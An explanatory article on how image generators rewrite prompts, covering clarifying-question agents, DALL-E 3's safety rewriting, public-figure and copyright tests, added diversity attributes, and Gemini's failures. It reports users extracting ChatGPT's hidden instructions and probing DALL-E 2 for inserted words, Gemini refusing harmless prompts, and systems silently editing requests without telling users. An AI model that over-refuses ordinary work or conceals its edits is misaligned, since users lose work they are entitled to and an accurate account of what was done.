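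A system can also offer several interpretations and let the user pick. This helps with intent only if the interpretations serve different purposes, which four descriptions of the same golden retriever do not. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) makes this point about earlier tools, which suggest variations on the wording of the current prompt. Its system suggests different directions for the idea before generating any images. For a hiking club's app icon, these might be a mountain, a boot or a trail sign.

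*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, by Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, describes an agent that works with a person over several rounds. In each round it shows a set of images, uses the person's choice to estimate their preferences, and expands the prompt again to produce a better set. The researchers trained it partly on choices that human raters had made over successive rounds. People don't have to explain their preferences to such a system, but they can only choose from the images it shows them.

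### Systems that ask first

Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind built agents that ask the user questions before generating an image. A language model uses the prompt to list what the picture might contain, how likely each item is and how much it matters. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the agent might estimate a 9% chance of an American breakfast and a 35% chance of a fork.

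One of their agents uses these numbers to choose its questions. It multiplies the importance of each detail by its entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for dog breeds, and asks about the detail with the highest result. Wen and colleagues use nearly the same rule:

$$\text{value of asking about }v=\alpha_v\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the importance of detail *v*, and $p_i$ is the probability of each possible answer. Suppose there are four equally likely breeds and four equally likely collar colors, so each detail has an entropy of 2 bits. If the breed has an importance of 0.9 and the collar 0.1, their values are 1.8 and 0.2, so the agent asks about the breed. If the user has already typed "terrier", the uncertainty about the breed falls and the agent can ask about something else.

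To test their agents, Hahn and colleagues had a language model play a user who wanted a particular image and answered from a detailed description of it. These are the results for the best agent after 15 rounds of questions, compared with drawing straight from the short prompt:

| Test set | Match with the full description, no questions | After questions | Resemblance to the target image, no questions | After questions |
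|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photos) | 0.298 | 0.775 | 0.517 | 0.658 |
| ImageInWords (photos and cartoons) | 0.371 | 0.662 | 0.515 | 0.588 |
| DesignBench (art and design) | 0.353 | 0.955 | 0.544 | 0.692 |

The match with the description improved far more than the resemblance to the picture. That makes sense, because the answers came from the description, and even a long description leaves many details of a picture unspecified. On ImageInWords, the match with the description stopped improving after about 10 rounds.

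The best agent worked from the conversation so far and a set of written principles, such as not asking for information the user had already given. It didn't use the probabilities. The agent that followed the formula sometimes asked pointless questions, such as whether there was a cake when the prompt had mentioned one. The formula is sound, but it depends on a language model's estimates of likelihood and importance, which can be poor.

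Hahn and colleagues also report that people preferred the agents' images in more than 80% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 75%, because raters ranked four images at a time and three of them came from agents. When raters judged content, the ordinary generator's image came first in 13% to 22% of rankings, depending on the test set, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The preference for the agents' images was real but moderate, and it was clearest for design images.

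Wen and colleagues tested their system with 128 people who had ideas of their own. Each person spent up to 15 minutes on an assigned task, such as designing a logo, a poster or a dream interior. Half wrote and revised their own prompts. The other half answered multiple-choice questions with a sample picture for each option, and the system turned their answers into a prompt.

People who answered questions rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8% higher, and needed an average of 4.88 rounds of images instead of 8.06. The groups did not differ significantly in reported mental effort or frustration. Because people were judging their own ideas, the study comes closer to testing whether images match intentions than any test based on a target. But the comparison group had no rewriter, so the study doesn't show that asking real users questions works better than guessing what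 they want. Only the simulated test compared those two approaches.

The number of rounds doesn't measure how much work the questions add. Participants answered between 10 and 11 questions each on average, and rated only about half of them useful. The system also had to generate a picture for every option. Some participants wanted to skip questions or go back, and one found the system slow. In Hahn and colleagues' survey, 91% of people thought clarifying questions could help them, but about a third of those chose only "could help", and respondents were judging a proposal rather than a tool they had used for some time.

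Questions can also change what people want. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study said a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". This is a benefit if the preference already existed, but a list of options can also steer people. Participants chose "Other" in fewer than 5% of their answers. The researchers suggest that either the options covered most preferences or typing an answer was too much effort. Someone who wants an elderly gray terrier but is shown pictures of four popular breeds might just click on the closest one.

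## Rewriting requests to meet safety rules

Sometimes a system deliberately changes a request because the request breaks the company's rules. The rewriter can replace famous names and brands with generic descriptions and tone down violent or sexual content.

In its system card for DALL-E 3, OpenAI gives three examples from its own testing:

- "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii", in a floral shirt and playing the ukulele, became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", with the same shirt and ukulele.
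- LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became a professional basketball player as a jockey.
- Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became a "well-respected elderly black politician" in a Black Panther suit.

The basketball prompt keeps the joke of a very tall man on a racehorse. The beach prompt loses most of its joke because "a political leader" could be almost anyone. The Mandela rewrite removes the real person but keeps the Marvel superhero costume, so it may replace one problem with another.

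The instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT include rules for such substitutions, and *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an adapted version. A president or prime minister becomes a "politician", a king or queen becomes a "public figure", and the Pope becomes a "religious figure". The rewriter must keep the person's gender and physique and make only a few minimal changes. It can keep a name that will appear only as text in the picture, such as a president's name on a poster.

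### Where rewriting fitted among DALL-E 3's controls

This table compares rewriting with OpenAI's other controls for DALL-E 3, including one that worked inside the generator:

| Control | What it acted on | What happened to a problem request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by ChatGPT | The conversation | ChatGPT declined to write an image prompt |
| Input classifiers | Messages between the user and ChatGPT | The system refused the request |
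| Blocklists | Words and names in the text | The system could refuse the request |
| Rewriting | The user prompt | The request went ahead in altered form |
| Output classifiers | The finished image | The system could withhold the image |
| Steering away from sexual images | The generator's noise removal | The system drew the picture again |

OpenAI added the steering because the early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, even from a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic in the park. When an output classifier flagged a picture, the system sent the same prompt back to DALL-E 3, and the classifier guided each step of noise removal away from sexual content. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke this problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%. This control also let the request go ahead without telling the user, but it left the expanded prompt unchanged,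 so even a developer who read that prompt would find no sign of the steering.

The order of rewriting and filtering also affects which requests are blocked. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* explains that the Azure version of DALL-E 3 rewrote requests before applying content filtering. The rewriting steered requests away from studio characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful or violent content. If the filter then checked the rewritten text, it could allow a milder version of a request that it would have blocked if filtering had come first.

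No single control is reliable, and some people deliberately word their requests to get around one.

### What the public-figure tests measured

OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from early users of DALL-E 3 and found public figures in about 3,500 images, or less than 2.6%. Some appeared when users hadn't named anyone, for example in response to "a famous pop-star". The company then added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output classifier for public figures, and ran two tests.

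In one test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that asked for images of public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images generated by the early version of DALL-E 3 and in none of those generated by the launch version.

The early rate of 2.5% was low for prompts that explicitly requested famous people, probably because the early version already had some protection. The Kim Jong-un example shows that that version rewrote at least some prompts. The fall to zero therefore measures the effect of strengthening the controls, and the effect of having any controls at all was presumably much larger. Zero in a sample of 500 is also compatible with a small failure rate. If 0.6% of such images showed a public figure, a sample of 500 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none.

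The other test used 500 prompts from early users that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures. These prompts were less explicit than GPT-4's. With the launch version, ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one, so roughly one in 50 of the pictures showed a public figure.

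Neither test shows what rewriting achieved, because OpenAI measured all the controls together. Rewriting may have produced most of the 36.5%, or many of those prompts may have been harmless once the generator interpreted them. The 29.0% could include a large number of failed rewrites. If the rewriter removed a name and the generator drew the person anyway, the output classifier should have caught the picture, and OpenAI would have counted this as a refusal by the image component. To isolate the effect of rewriting, OpenAI would have had to run the same prompts with and without it while the other controls were off.

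### Why a person can reappear after the name is gone

Even after a name is removed from a prompt, the rest of the description may still identify the person. OpenAI uses its three rewritten prompts to illustrate that the early version sometimes drew public figures without an explicit request. "A political leader" fits thousands of people, but most pictures of political leaders in a training set probably show a few very famous ones.

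Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures whose captions mention a plumber and a video game, and 950 of them show Mario, the Nintendo character. An image generator trained on them will usually draw Mario when a prompt mentions a plumber and a video game, even if the prompt doesn't name him. Luxi He and colleagues found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. They call this indirect anchoring, and it can give users a copyrighted character by accident.

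More detailed prompts make a generator more likely to produce a recognizable character, even when they leave out the character's name. He et al. gave an open generator, Playground v2.5, lists of keywords describing each of 50 well-known characters without naming them. With ten keywords per character, an automatic detector recognized 14 of the 50. With 20 keywords it recognized 28, and with 50 keywords about 30, as many as when the prompt was just the name.

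Two purposes of rewriting conflict here, because the rewriter should add detail to improve the picture but leave out any detail that identifies a person or character it is meant to avoid. Training on detailed captions may strengthen the link between such details and the character. If a captioner describes a picture of Mario as a man with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls, the generator learns to connect that description with Mario even if the caption never names him.

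### Rewriting tested on copyrighted characters

Luxi He and colleagues compared images of fictional characters made with and without prompt rewriting, a comparison the public-figure tests lack. They chose 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and had Playground v2.5 draw each one, first from its name and then from GPT-4's rewrite of the name. GPT-4's instructions were adapted from the text extracted from ChatGPT. Companies have a legal reason to care, since a court in China has held an image service liable for pictures of the character Ultraman.

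GPT-4's instructions were to describe a different character, with different colors, hair or other defining features. For "Mario", it removed the name but kept almost everything else that identifies him, describing a character from classic video games, a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls.

The researchers also tried negative prompts, which list what a picture should not contain. A diffusion model predicts the noise in a partly finished picture *x* twice at each step, once with the prompt *c* and once with the negative prompt *n*, and combines the two:

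$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x,n)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x,n)\bigr]$$

He and colleagues set the strength *s* to 3, so the result is three times the prediction from the prompt minus twice the prediction from the negative prompt. Suppose the rewritten prompt pushes the picture towards a red cap with a force of 1, and the negative prompt, which contains "Mario", does so with a force of 0.8. The combined push is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. If only the rewritten prompt suggests a wrench, also with a force of 1, the push towards a wrench is 3. The picture therefore still shows a plumber but is less likely to show a red cap.

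For each method, the researchers counted how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V recognized in the images. They also measured whether each image fitted a general description of the character, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. These are averages over three runs:

| What the generator received | Characters recognized | Fit with the general description |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Name, with a negative prompt of the name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
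| Rewritten prompt | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten prompt, with the name as a negative prompt | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten prompt, with a negative prompt of the name and ten keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone removed a little over half of the recognizable characters, and rewriting combined with the longest negative prompt removed about 86%. On three other open image generators, the combination reduced the number of recognizable characters from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. It worked less well on a video generator, where the number fell from 28 to 11.

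The rewrites that failed tended to stay closer to the character. On average they contained 0.67 of the five words that appeared most often with the character's name in LAION captions, compared with 0.39 for the rewrites that succeeded. He and colleagues also produced 100 rewrites per character and ranked them by how similar their embeddings were to the name's. The most similar rewrites produced 20 recognizable characters and the least similar produced 12, so choosing the least similar of several rewrites would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

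The counts are approximate because GPT-4V's judgments matched those of the majority of six human raters on 82.5% of a sample of 200 images. It may have counted characters that weren't there and missed others, but these errors are probably too small to explain the difference between 30 and 14. More importantly, the rewriting only approximates OpenAI's. The researchers adapted the instructions to emphasize copyright, and they used open generators for the main comparison because DALL-E 3 doesn't accept negative prompts. However, they found that DALL-E 3 itself sometimes drew well-known characters from descriptions without names.

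Negative prompts also require the system to identify the character to avoid, which is easy when the user types "Mario" but harder when they describe him. In a separate test, a language model recognized descriptions of copyrighted characters with 95% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary prompts. A system that relied on it would occasionally apply a negative prompt for a character the user never had in mind.

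The improvement in the last column of the table doesn't necessarily mean that rewriting gave users more of what they wanted. For this measure, He and colleagues assumed that a user might still be satisfied with a picture that shows the character's general traits. An unfamiliar cartoon mouse would therefore count as a good result for a person who asked for Mickey Mouse. Some people would be happy with any cartoon mouse, but someone making a birthday cake for a child who loves Mickey would not.

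### A silent edit compared with an open refusal

The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* described the rewriting as "essentially a stealth moderation system". The complaint is mainly about the secrecy. If a user asks for Kim Jong-un and ChatGPT quietly draws an unnamed political leader, the user may conclude that the generator is bad at likenesses and keep rewording a request that can't succeed. If ChatGPT refused instead, the user would learn that there is a rule and could disagree with it, ask for something else or use another tool.

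A silent edit can also hide mistakes in applying the rule. He and colleagues explain that the original Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, who wore no white gloves, is out of copyright in the United States, while the later version with gloves is still protected. A rewriter that replaces every named character with a generic one would keep a user from getting the old Mickey, even though drawing him is probably lawful. The user could contest a refusal on these grounds but might never notice a silent edit.

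Removing a name can also take away information about style. OpenAI illustrates this with two pictures, one of a "Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features" and bright colors, and the other from the same description without the reference to Picasso. The words "abstract" and "bright" cover many styles, so a user who wanted a Cubist cat would be unlikely to get one from the edited prompt.

The main argument for editing is that refusals stop many harmless requests. Most people who mention a brand or a celebrity aren't trying to deceive anyone, and many of them would accept a generic soda can or an unnamed singer. OpenAI (2025) measured the effects of refusals in GPT-4o's image generator, the successor to DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. In one test, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. Ordinary users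 probably meet fewer wrongful refusals, because such tests usually include many borderline prompts, but the increase is still large compared with the gain in safety.

A refusal is more honest than a silent edit, but it can also be unhelpful if it doesn't identify the words to change. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that even at its low moderation setting, the API rejected image requests that ChatGPT always accepted. The error message only attributed the rejection to "the safety system" and suggested contacting OpenAI if it was a mistake.

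A system could avoid most of these problems by telling the user when it edits a request. One sentence, such as "I can't draw real people, so I've drawn an unnamed leader instead", would let the user keep the picture or give up on the idea. The instructions that He and colleagues adapted, however, barred the rewriter from discussing copyright policies in its responses. Companies may worry that explaining a rule helps people get around it. That worry makes sense for dangerous material, but much less for celebrities and cartoon characters, because the rules about them are easy to guess.

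A silent edit is easier to justify when it removes something the user never requested, such as the unwanted nudity in the picnic pictures, than when it removes a name that was the point of the request, as in a political cartoon.

### The safety layers in 2026

Rewriting no longer appears among the safety layers that OpenAI lists for its image products. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes classifiers that can block a request before it reaches the image model. A monitoring model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks the text, any uploaded images and the finished picture, and blocks whatever breaks the rules.

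OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement. Language models now carry out the first policy check, and the system also analyzes uploaded images together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. This description covers the products as of the card's publication. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version.

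Classifiers and reasoning monitors have replaced rewriting as named safety layers. The main language model in OpenAI's API still revises prompts, but OpenAI says the purpose is better performance. The model may still replace some names when it revises a prompt, since a company's list of safety layers doesn't have to include everything a model does with a request.

A form of rewriting also survives in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, which makes unsafe requests safe through an approach that OpenAI calls safe completions. The company tested both modes with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules:

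| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the safety checks caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| All generated images that broke the rules and escaped the checks | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI attributes the difference in the top row to the transformation of requests. Thinking mode produced fewer than a third as many violating images as instant mode, but the checks caught a smaller proportion of them, perhaps because the remaining violations were subtler. As a result, violating images escaped the checks in almost the same share of attempts in both modes. The main benefit was that many requests that would have been blocked produced an acceptable image instead. The checks caught violating images in about 21% of attempts in instant mode and about 6% in thinking mode.

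The results for Images 2.5 varied widely by subject. When OpenAI tested the stronger of its two models with prompts written to elicit forbidden images, 77.0% led to a safe picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. For sexual content, 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe picture and the system blocked 89.1%. For political content, 90.4% led to a safe picture and the system blocked 9.2%.

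OpenAI doesn't report how the safe pictures differed from the requests. Some prompts may have been less harmful than their writers intended, and the model may simply have drawn what they described. But if a prompt did ask for something forbidden, a safe picture must have left it out or changed it. The system may therefore still quietly alter political requests much more often than sexual ones, which it mostly blocks. If so, users would have even less evidence of the changes than with DALL-E 3, because a change made inside the image model needn't appear in any expanded prompt.

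## Adding gender and ethnicity to people the user did not describe

Safety rules mostly make a rewriter remove details from a prompt, such as a celebrity's name, but OpenAI has also used rewriting to add a gender and an ethnicity to people the user did not describe.

Without added details about gender and ethnicity, DALL-E 3 mostly drew people who looked white, young and female. A picture of a young white woman is a reasonable response to "a portrait of a veterinarian", but if nearly everyone who enters that prompt gets one, the images together give the impression that hardly anyone else does the job. After OpenAI found this skew in images from an early trial, it had ChatGPT describe people in more varied ways when rewriting prompts.

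### The hidden words in DALL-E 2

OpenAI had already tried something similar with its previous generator. On July 18, 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also did not explain how the technique worked.

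Users tested whether the system was adding words to their prompts. Andy Baio typed the unfinished phrase "a sign that spells", because a word added to the end of the prompt would probably appear on the sign. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that he got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022). Zhang also asked for a stick figure in front of a sign and got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

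These results strongly suggested that extra words were reaching the generator, since DALL-E 2 rarely produced readable text that wasn't in the prompt. They couldn't show how often this happened or how the system chose the words. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that if a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

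Those weights are reasonable for a firefighter who could be anywhere but much less suitable for a fire crew in rural Norway, even though neither prompt specifies race or gender.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI fixed "not the model but the user" by adding words to people's prompts and leaving the generator unchanged. This is accurate, but someone looking at the pictures may not care which component made them varied. The secrecy seems a more serious problem, because users couldn't see the added word and so couldn't remove it when it didn't suit the picture.

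### How DALL-E 3 decided when to add something

DALL-E 2's additions apparently went at the end of the prompt. With DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote the whole description, so it could attach an attribute to the right person. OpenAI had the model add attributes only when the prompt left a person undescribed. It would add them to "a veterinarian" but not to "a Black woman who works as a veterinarian."

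The rewriter therefore has to decide whether a prompt needs attributes and, if so, which ones. OpenAI's evaluation covered both decisions. It checked whether the rewriter changed the prompts that needed changing, and it measured the mix of races and genders that the rewriter added. The company compared its original instructions with a version tuned to produce more varied descriptions. It also tested what happened when a second language model rewrote the prompt again:

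| Instructions for ChatGPT | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent the behavior OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI doesn't list the tasks. It warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of images were diverse or that the rewriter handled 64% of requests correctly.

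OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with the tuned instructions but without a second rewriter, which would have made the system slower and more complex. The launched system scored 64.0. Tuning the instructions had raised the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3 points OpenAI knew it could gain with the best combination.

### Additions in the wrong place, and missing ones

OpenAI published some of the failures. In one, the subject was a kingdom of tiny potato kings, but the expanded prompt added two humans: a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles. The rewriter had followed the general aim of describing varied people even though the scene needed none.

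Another pair of prompts described an elderly gentleman with tan skin reading a newspaper in a park, and differed only in that one called him Japanese. Adding "Japanese" changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him, probably because the generator learned the word from pictures in which Japanese people often appeared in Japanese surroundings. A user who wanted a particular kind of park could get a different one because of an attribute they never requested.

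An attribute given to one person can also affect how others in the image look. OpenAI tested a concert scene with a male guitarist and a female violinist whose ethnicity was unspecified. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but describing him as African did not have a similar effect. So a rewriter that describes one person may also influence how the others look, and it is not easy to predict when.

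The rewriter also failed to add diversity wording to some prompts where it would have helped. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. For "a group of rich people", the expanded prompt began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed any real variety. For just "rich people", the expanded prompt didn't mention diversity, and the images mostly lacked it.

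They also generated 20 images of "a successful person", and all 20 showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young. None of the expanded prompts mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, although a typical one specified a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the skyline. The rewriter had added these stereotypical signs of success, and the image generator had then added the stereotype that successful people are young white men.

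OpenAI may have loosened its instructions by then. The text extracted from ChatGPT included a rule that assigned ancestries with equal probability, but *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that this rule disappeared in January 2024.

The word "diverse" may also be too vague to work well. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) describes a test in which four language models rewrote prompts about jobs for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nine of the jobs had a bias towards men and five towards women. The share of people of color rose from 25.4% to around 55% with three of the language models and to 47.5% with Llama.

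With the original prompts, eight sets of four images contained no women and four sets contained no men. Every set included the underrepresented gender after Claude rewrote the prompts, but seven sets still didn't after Llama rewrote them. ChatGPT and Claude often did better because they described specific, visible features instead of just adding the word "diverse". The test was small, but the explanation is plausible, since an image generator can draw a gray-haired woman more easily than it can show diversity in a portrait of one person.

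### What went wrong with Gemini

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users soon posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that the app seemed to refuse requests for white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day, a senior vice president published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

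Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, Raghavan wrote, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for. Raghavan named two faults:

- The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
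- The model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly interpreted them as sensitive.

The first fault explains the soldiers and Vikings, and the second probably explains at least some of the refusals. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to generate images of any group.

A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't specify race would produce the first fault. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify race, but the country and date largely determine who could be in the picture, so a system has to consider what a request implies as well as what it states. Raghavan doesn't say whether Gemini added words to prompts or Google built in the preference for variety some other way, so this may not have been a failure of prompt expansion.

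Google first turned off images of people. It promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but it didn't describe a new rule. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator also drew criticism for racially diverse pictures of the US Founding Fathers.

### The cost in historical accuracy

A few months later, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a request for diversity distorts pictures of the past. Each of its 756 test cases is a group of people in a real historical event. The researchers used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to establish which races or genders had taken part, and two people who checked a sample judged about 93% of these labels correct.

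The researchers asked DALL-E 3 to show representative faces from each group, with and without a phrase encouraging diversity. An automatic classifier then assigned each face to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders. Two of their measures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{groups correctly shown}+\text{groups correctly absent}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

$$\text{excess diversity}=\frac{\text{groups shown}-\text{groups really involved}}{\text{all possible groups}}$$

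Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. Of the seven groups, one is correctly present and four are correctly absent, so accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. The Black and East Asian groups are wrongly present, so excess diversity is 2/7, or 29%.

These are the results for a phrase suggesting that anyone could have had the role, regardless of race or gender:

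| What DALL-E 3 received | Accuracy on race | Excess racial diversity | Accuracy on gender | Excess gender diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.90% | 18.98% | 78.36% | 5.22% |
| Request with the diversity phrase | 56.39% | 31.01% | 69.72% | 21.13% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.46% | 14.40% | 79.25% | 0.94% |

Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points on both race and gender. Wan and colleagues report that, averaged over two diversity phrases, accuracy dropped by 11.03% and excess diversity rose by 181.66%. The 181.66% rise is less dramatic than it looks, because it averages rises of about 57% for race and about 307% for gender, and excess diversity for gender started close to zero.

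The phrases made the picture more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases. In 63.8% of those cases, the picture also became less accurate, so both changes occurred in about 35% of all cases.

Even when the request didn't mention diversity, DALL-E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the racial groups, so removing the additions wouldn't be enough to get the history right. Some of those errors may have come from OpenAI's own additions, because the researchers used the API, where DALL-E 3 normally rewrote prompts. The classifier will also have made mistakes.

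The experiment also tested a cruder method than OpenAI's. The researchers added the phrase to every request, whereas a good conditional rewriter would leave most historical scenes unchanged. The results are therefore best taken as a measure of the drawbacks of adding diversity without checking the context.

In the version shown in the last row of the table, a language model looked up who had taken part and added those facts to the image prompt, and accuracy rose above that of the plain request. Telling the model to think step by step was less reliable. Even when it concluded that only men had been involved, it could go on to plan how to change this, because it still had the instruction to be diverse. The facts seem to help most when the system looks for them specifically.

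### How newer systems draw undescribed people

OpenAI's fullest published comparison is from March 2025, when GPT-4o replaced DALL-E 3 as the image generator in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests with prompts for single people, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and a separate test with subjects whose demographics are fixed, such as the Founding Fathers:

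| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Single people who appeared male | 86% | 79% |
| Single people who appeared white | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |
| Correct attributes where the subject fixes them | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o was more varied and more accurate about history, so a better model can improve both. But it still drew only one gender in 20 attempts for 54% of the profession prompts.

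DALL-E 3's images showed mostly men in the 2025 test, though OpenAI had found mostly women in the 2023 trial. The difference may come from the prompts, which early users wrote for the trial and OpenAI chose for the later test. If so, any figure for "the default person" depends heavily on the prompts used.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports an outside test, run in January 2026, of two later models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The test ran each of four nearly synonymous prompts 400 times per model, producing 3,200 images. An automatic classifier labeled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, and GPT drew men 70.6% of the time.

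GPT's choice of gender depended heavily on the wording:

| Prompt (each followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Few users would expect "someone" and "a human being" to produce different genders. The racial figures are less certain, because the classifier labeled nearly all of Gemini's people white, even though a separate color measurement found a fair number with medium skin tones. The study also tested each product as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of the image generator from those of any prompt rewriting. OpenAI's test found 67% white people and this study found 96.9%, but the prompts and classifiers differed, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's models got worse.

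OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 report how often the systems produce forbidden images, but not the gender or ethnicity of the people in ordinary ones.

A rewriter's instructions can make the skew worse even if they never mention race or gender. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested eight recent generators and found that the four that use a language model to interpret the prompt produced more skewed sets of people than the other four. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But when the researchers removed the default instructions from systems with a language model, words like "botanist" became less strongly associated with one gender in the text representation that guides the image.

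Specifying one attribute could also make the others more skewed. For example, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair, so a user who adds a word to correct one default may trigger another.

Park and colleagues built a correction called FairPro. It has the language model identify the stereotypes a prompt is likely to trigger, then write new instructions for that prompt. Details the user specified must stay fixed, so "a female data engineer" remains female while her age and ethnicity can vary. FairPro reduced the skew, and Qwen-Image's GenEval score fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874. It increased computation by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for a smaller generator.

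### Who should choose the default

Defenders of added attributes point out that no output is neutral. The results for "someone" and "a human being" support them, because the user had not asked for either women or men. Without additions, the training data and the generator's quirks determine who appears. This is a good reason for a company to consider its default carefully, but it doesn't establish which default is right. The set of doctors shown would differ depending on whether the default followed the world population, the makeup of the profession in one country, or equal shares for every group.

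Critics reply that images should follow the user's words and the facts. Popular AI describes how annoying it is when a tool changes the characters in a user's brief, and cites a 2022 complaint from a user making storyboards whose characters changed ethnicity from one image to the next. Baum and Villasenor want more variety in pictures of successful people, but also argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect who lives there.

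The companies agree with much of this in principle. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should follow requests for specific people and respect historical settings, so the Gemini images failed to meet Google's own standard as well as its critics'. OpenAI expects its model to follow attributes the user specifies even if the result is historically inaccurate, so a user who asks for a Black Founding Father should get one.

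The harder disagreement is about the prompt "a veterinarian", where neither the words nor the facts determine the person's gender or ethnicity. One picture of one vet can't be diverse, so adding these attributes helps only across many users' images, while an unwanted attribute affects the particular user who has to correct it. That seems a minor problem when the user had nobody in mind and can easily ask for a change. It is a bigger problem when they can't see why the picture keeps coming out differently from what they wanted.

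Making the default visible would reduce that cost. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let users choose the mix of people they want before the system generates a set of images. The choice might be equal shares, statistics for a profession or a custom mix. A language model looks up any statistics and records its sources and its confidence in them. The system then writes separate prompts for each group and allocates the images according to:

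$$N_i\approx q_iN$$

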